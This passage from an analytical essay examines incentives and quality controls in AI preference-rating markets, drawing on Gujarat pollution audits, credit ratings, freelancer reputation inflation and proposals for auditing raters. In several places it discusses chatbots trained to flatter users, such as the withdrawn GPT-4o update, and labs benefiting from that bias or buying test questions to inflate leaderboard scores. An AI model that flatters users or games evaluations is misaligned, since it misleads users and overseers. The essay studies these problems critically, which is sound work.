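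In March 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, an interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among the measures he cared about (BG2Pod, *ChatGPT*, 2026). He chose long-term retention and said, "I would put all my points there." He argued that people who still come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. He also attributed recent updates, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, to taking a lot of user feedback and "methodically" addressing it, which could mean fixing common complaints, training on thumbs ratings, or something in between.

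Three-month retention is a better measure than a click or next-day return, because by then users have had time to learn whether the advice was good. It would also reflect the loss of users who quit after realising that the product wastes their time. But it would count people who are dependent on the chatbot as successes for as long as they stay.

OpenAI has strong reasons to want more visits. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI has also turned to advertising, which its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes as useful to people close to a decision. A subscriber pays the same for three visits a month as for thirty, but each extra visit from a user who sees advertisements is another chance to show one. The argument that OpenAI profits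 only by being useful is therefore weaker for these users than for subscribers.

OpenAI's written rules have moved closer to the idea of considered judgment. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It asks models to consider how users might respond if they had relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, such as when someone is about to send an angry email they may regret. It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and acts on its own guess.

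The Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) has since presented tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the document. Such tests give the company a score to weigh against a good A/B result, whereas in April 2025 it had only its testers' feeling that something was off.

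## Who pays, who checks and what reforms can change

OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and no regulator had to order it to. This example lends some support to the view that labs will fix bad ratings themselves. A lab buys data to improve its model, so if the data make the model worse, it can notice and buy from another supplier.

### What buyers can detect

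A lab can find out what a vendor's data are worth by training one copy of a model with them and another without, then comparing the two. Engineers call this an ablation. A test of 5,000 questions would easily distinguish 73 percent accuracy from 70 percent. The lab doesn't have to work out which raters were careless, so it avoids much of the difficulty of monitoring effort.

Labs have good reason to run such tests because data can be expensive. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's behaviour. At those prices, ten thousand records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million. According to the article, model makers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases, run ablations and blacklist suppliers whose data are a mess.

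Labs can also leave a data company quickly. The labs that dropped Scale in 2025 moved to other data companies (Perrigo, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*, 2025). In December 2026, Scale confirmed that it had cut jobs in the team that serves AI labs, but said it was still investing in that business. A person familiar with the matter put the number of jobs cut in the dozens (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026).

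But the clients that left Scale in 2025 did so mainly over its neutrality, not the quality of its ratings. OpenAI may be an exception. When *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Fortune, 2025) reported that it was leaving, OpenAI insisted that it had begun to leave long before the deal, according to *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025). Quality may therefore have played a part in its decision.

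Google's behaviour is harder to reconcile with strict market discipline. It stayed with Scale through the reported flood of spam, and Landymore writes that the two companies parted only after Meta's investment. Scale says it removed the spam before delivery, which would have given Google less reason to leave. If it didn't, Google, one of the world's most capable buyers, either failed to notice the spam or stayed despite it.

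After investing in Scale, Meta also worked with one of its rivals, Mercor, and was a key Mercor client by 2026, according to The Next Web. Meta then paused that work after a data leak, the Huxiu article reports, so security was again the issue.

Meta also drafted its own engineers to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open revolt in the 6,500-person unit and reported that even the company's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Using employees removes the vendor's commercial motives, but people who resent the work may not do it carefully.

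### Errors that a buyer may want to keep

Ablations are best at catching random noise, which makes answers worse without making them more popular. They are less useful for catching errors that improve the metric the lab is tracking. If raters favour flattery and the lab compares its two models by users' votes, the flattering data will look like the better purchase.

A lab might not remove such an error even if it knew about it. Suppose removing a bias toward flattery makes answers more accurate, which brings in $1 million of extra business, but also reduces daily visits, which costs $1.5 million. The lab would lose $500,000 overall. Labs sometimes remove such biases anyway, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, but that came after a public embarrassment.

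Scores on public tests create a similar temptation. The Huxiu article cites reports that some companies buy test questions to climb leaderboards. It also notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that a check of 138 of its problems had found substantial faults in 59.4 percent. An ablation that relies on a faulty test can make bad data look useful.

Market discipline therefore probably works well against gibberish and random ratings. It is weaker when the buyer and the vendor both benefit from numbers that look good, a familiar problem in other markets.

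### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons and reports to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Under the rules, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

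Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
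2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

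Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
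|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported compliance less often at plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the programme can't alone explain the improvement.

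About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, since capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

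The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour where they had consequences. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

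Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They can't say how much each of its four parts contributed, because they introduced all four together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they didn't randomise it separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors weren't assigned at random.

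The closest parallel to the Gujarat audits is a vendor that measures the quality of its own data and sends the figures to a lab. Like the auditors, the people who measure the quality depend on the company that wants a good result. The lab is in the regulator's position and can commission its own checks. The analogy no longer holds when the lab also benefits from the error, because then no one fills the regulator's role.

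The comparison is also limited because some ratings are matters of taste. A second instrument can show that a pollution reading is false, but a second rater who prefers the other of two condolence letters doesn't show that the first rater was wrong. Gujarat's method applies directly to ratings of factual claims, such as those about drug interactions. For questions of taste, an auditor would have to compare groups of ratings instead of individual ones.

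### Credit ratings and rising scores

Companies that issue debt often pay the agencies that rate it. Griffin and Tang (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared one agency's business-oriented team, which issued ratings, with the internal team that monitored them. The monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

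Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study did not assign payment at random, and two agencies can disagree because they use different methods. But different methods alone would not obviously make the ratings differ more when more business was at stake.

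Arena is the nearest equivalent, and Strobl and Xia's approach would work there too. A researcher could compare Arena's ranking with one that model users pay for, and check whether the labs that spend most with Arena place higher on its ranking than on the other. Vendors of preference data are more like rating agencies paid by investors, because the lab that pays for the data also uses them. The conflict therefore arises mainly where the lab's interests differ from those of its users.

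Ratings in online marketplaces can become less informative even when no company pays for a good score. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The share of workers receiving the top rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

Star ratings might have risen because workers improved, so the researchers looked for a second measure of employers' satisfaction. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but the star ratings had risen much more. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in stars to employers lowering their standards.

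For ten months, the site also asked employers for a private rating that it showed to nobody. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4 percent publicly gave that worker at least four stars out of five. Some told the site they feared retaliation, and others didn't want to harm the worker.

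The site then began to publish the private ratings in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The ratings began rising immediately, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity did not keep employers candid once a low score could make someone lose work. The 2022 version of the study found that ratings had also become substantially more positive in other marketplaces, five in all.

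Little of this applies when a rater chooses between two chatbot answers. The rater has no reason to be lenient to the worse answer, and every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average can't rise. Inflation is more likely where vendors' reviewers score the work of other raters. A reviewer who knows that a low score could get a colleague suspended has the same reason to be lenient as the employers did.

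A vendor could also use private ratings to measure, fairly directly, how far raters' official answers differ from what they believe. It could ask some raters to judge a few items again in confidence, with no effect on anyone's pay, and compare the two sets of answers. The marketplace's experience suggests that the vendor should never use the confidential answers to decide which raters to keep.

### Audits that the vendor does not pay for

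Independent audits have the strongest evidence of any of the possible reforms, though that evidence comes from another industry. They address the vendor's motive to make its data look better than they are. The lab could hire the auditor itself, or several labs could pay into a shared fund and have auditors assigned at random, as in Gujarat. The auditor would have a random sample of the vendor's items rated again by people who have plenty of time and no connection with the vendor.

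Such an audit is cheap if it assesses the dataset rather than each rater. Suppose a vendor's raters choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, and unhurried raters would choose it 55 percent of the time. If the vendor's figure comes from enough ratings that chance hardly affects it, about 800 new judgments from unhurried raters would usually reveal the difference. Testing the effort of just one rater can take hundreds of expert checks.

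An audit of this kind can't show why the two groups differ, and it would miss a bias that both share. It also helps only if someone is willing to act on the result. A lab will probably act if it learns that its vendor has been selling it ratings that are mostly noise. If the audit finds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are training a model to flatter them, the lab may have reasons not to act, and only a body with some power over the lab could make it do so.

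### Repeated items and a "cannot judge" button

Raters sometimes give answers that don't reflect any belief they hold, and audits of the vendor's conduct won't find these answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose building checks for them into the data. Each check varies something that shouldn't change the answer of a rater with a settled view.

| Check | What inconsistent answers may indicate |
|---|---|
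| Repeat an item in a later session | The rater has no real view |
| Reword an item without changing its meaning | The rater formed a view on the spot |
| Change the order of the answers | The rater is saving effort |
| Ask several questions about the same quality | Raters understand the question differently |

Repeating items is an inexpensive way to check whether raters have settled views. Suppose a rater with settled views repeats an answer 90 percent of the time, and a rater without them repeats it half the time. A vendor could repeat ten items and flag anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than eight. This would wrongly flag about 7 percent of the raters with settled views and miss about 5 percent of those without. For someone who rates 200 items a week, the ten repeats would add 5 percent to that week's bill.

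Repeating a question can't by itself reveal that raters interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question in such cases, because personalising a model to each rater would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

Dropping inconsistent raters can shift the average rating, so a lab that does this should at least train one model with those raters' ratings and one without, to find out whether dropping them helps.

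A "cannot judge" button works earlier, by letting raters skip a judgment instead of making up an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Google did the opposite in 2024, when it stopped letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise.

It is hard to decide what to pay raters for pressing the button. In the earlier example, a careful comparison took 20 minutes and paid $4, or $12 an hour. If pressing the button takes two minutes and also pays $4, a rater can earn $120 an hour by declining everything. Paying 40 cents per press would match the careful rater's hourly wage, but skimming still earns $30 an hour, so a rater who only wants money would guess. The button therefore works best with hourly pay, and the vendor should watch for raters who use it suspiciously often. The button should also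 be separate from the one for ties, since "I can't tell whether this drug advice is right" and "these letters are equally good" call for different responses.

### Releasing ratings and working conditions

Publishing individual ratings would let others undo an aggregator's choices about filtering and averaging. The data already exist, so the main difficulty is protecting raters' privacy. Publishing them has already proved useful, since several of the findings about disagreement came from datasets whose creators released every rater's answers. Adding random identity codes and timestamps would also let researchers follow one rater through a session.

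Disclosing raters' pay, time limits and guidelines would let outsiders see the conditions under which they produced their labels. Readers who knew that raters had followed a rulebook would not mistake their labels for personal opinions, and they would trust a medical answer's accuracy less if they knew that raters had ten minutes to check it.

Disclosure takes little effort, but experience in Gujarat is a reason not to expect too much of it. Auditors there had to send the regulator a standardised report every year, and many of the reports were false. A vendor could likewise publish an attractive hourly wage that leaves out unpaid time. Figures comparing actual with paid minutes per task would be harder to distort, especially if an auditor could check them against the vendor's logs.

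### Raters under stress

Working conditions might also change what raters honestly prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from other work, such as labelling violent content.

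They propose this as a hypothesis and suggest tests for it, but they have not shown that it happens. Most evidence of strain among raters comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare chatbot answers.

This possibility deserves attention because a small shift in ratings could have a large effect on training. Suppose that 20 percent of ratings come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An even split would become 53 to 47, raising that answer's score by about 0.12. With the penalty weight of 0.04 from the length example, training could multiply the odds of a validating answer by about 20.

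Stress that affects a whole team would also make the data less informative than they look. If each of n people in a team gives one rating, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' ratings, the dataset is worth its size divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

For 1,000 raters in teams of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the ratings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to estimate but doesn't cause it.

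Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers should grow as they see more distressing material. The other four concern finished models:

- Emotional validation should be most marked on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different workforces should differ most on emotional prompts.
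- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation before redirecting a distressed user.
- On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, they should offer support more often than a stock refusal.

Outsiders can examine finished models, but a model may respond warmly to a lonely user because the company wanted it to. The first prediction is more informative, but testing it requires vendors' private records. Even those records could mislead if vendors give the most distressing work to particular kinds of people. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

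### Varying pay and deadlines at random

The randomized trial of time limits suggested earlier, which would separate the effects of rushing from raters' actual preferences, could also test pay. A vendor might randomly assign raters to earn either $12 or $18 an hour and to have either 10 or 20 minutes per comparison, with all four groups judging the same pairs.

Testing pay as well as time would not require a larger trial, because the vendor can compare the same 3,000 or so independent judgments first by time and then by pay. But judgments by the same rater are not fully independent. If each rater makes 20 judgments and the correlation between them is 0.05, the formula above gives a divisor of 1.95, so the vendor would need about 5,900 judgments from nearly 300 people. At an average of $3.75 per judgment, wages would come to roughly $22,000, or about 1.5 percent of the smaller data order described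 in the Huxiu article.

The same design could test the stress hypothesis without adding to anyone's distress. A vendor could give a random half of its raters longer breaks or fewer disturbing prompts than usual, then have everyone judge the same neutral test pairs.

Vendors have little reason to run and publish such a trial, since it might show that their normal deadlines produce worse data. A lab could require one as a condition of a large order, and would then learn whether longer deadlines are worth paying for.

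A week-long trial would miss some effects seen in a real workforce, because raters take time to learn which shortcuts pass inspection and higher pay may attract different people. To capture both, the vendor would have to vary the advertised wage at random, assign deadlines when people are hired, and follow them for several months.
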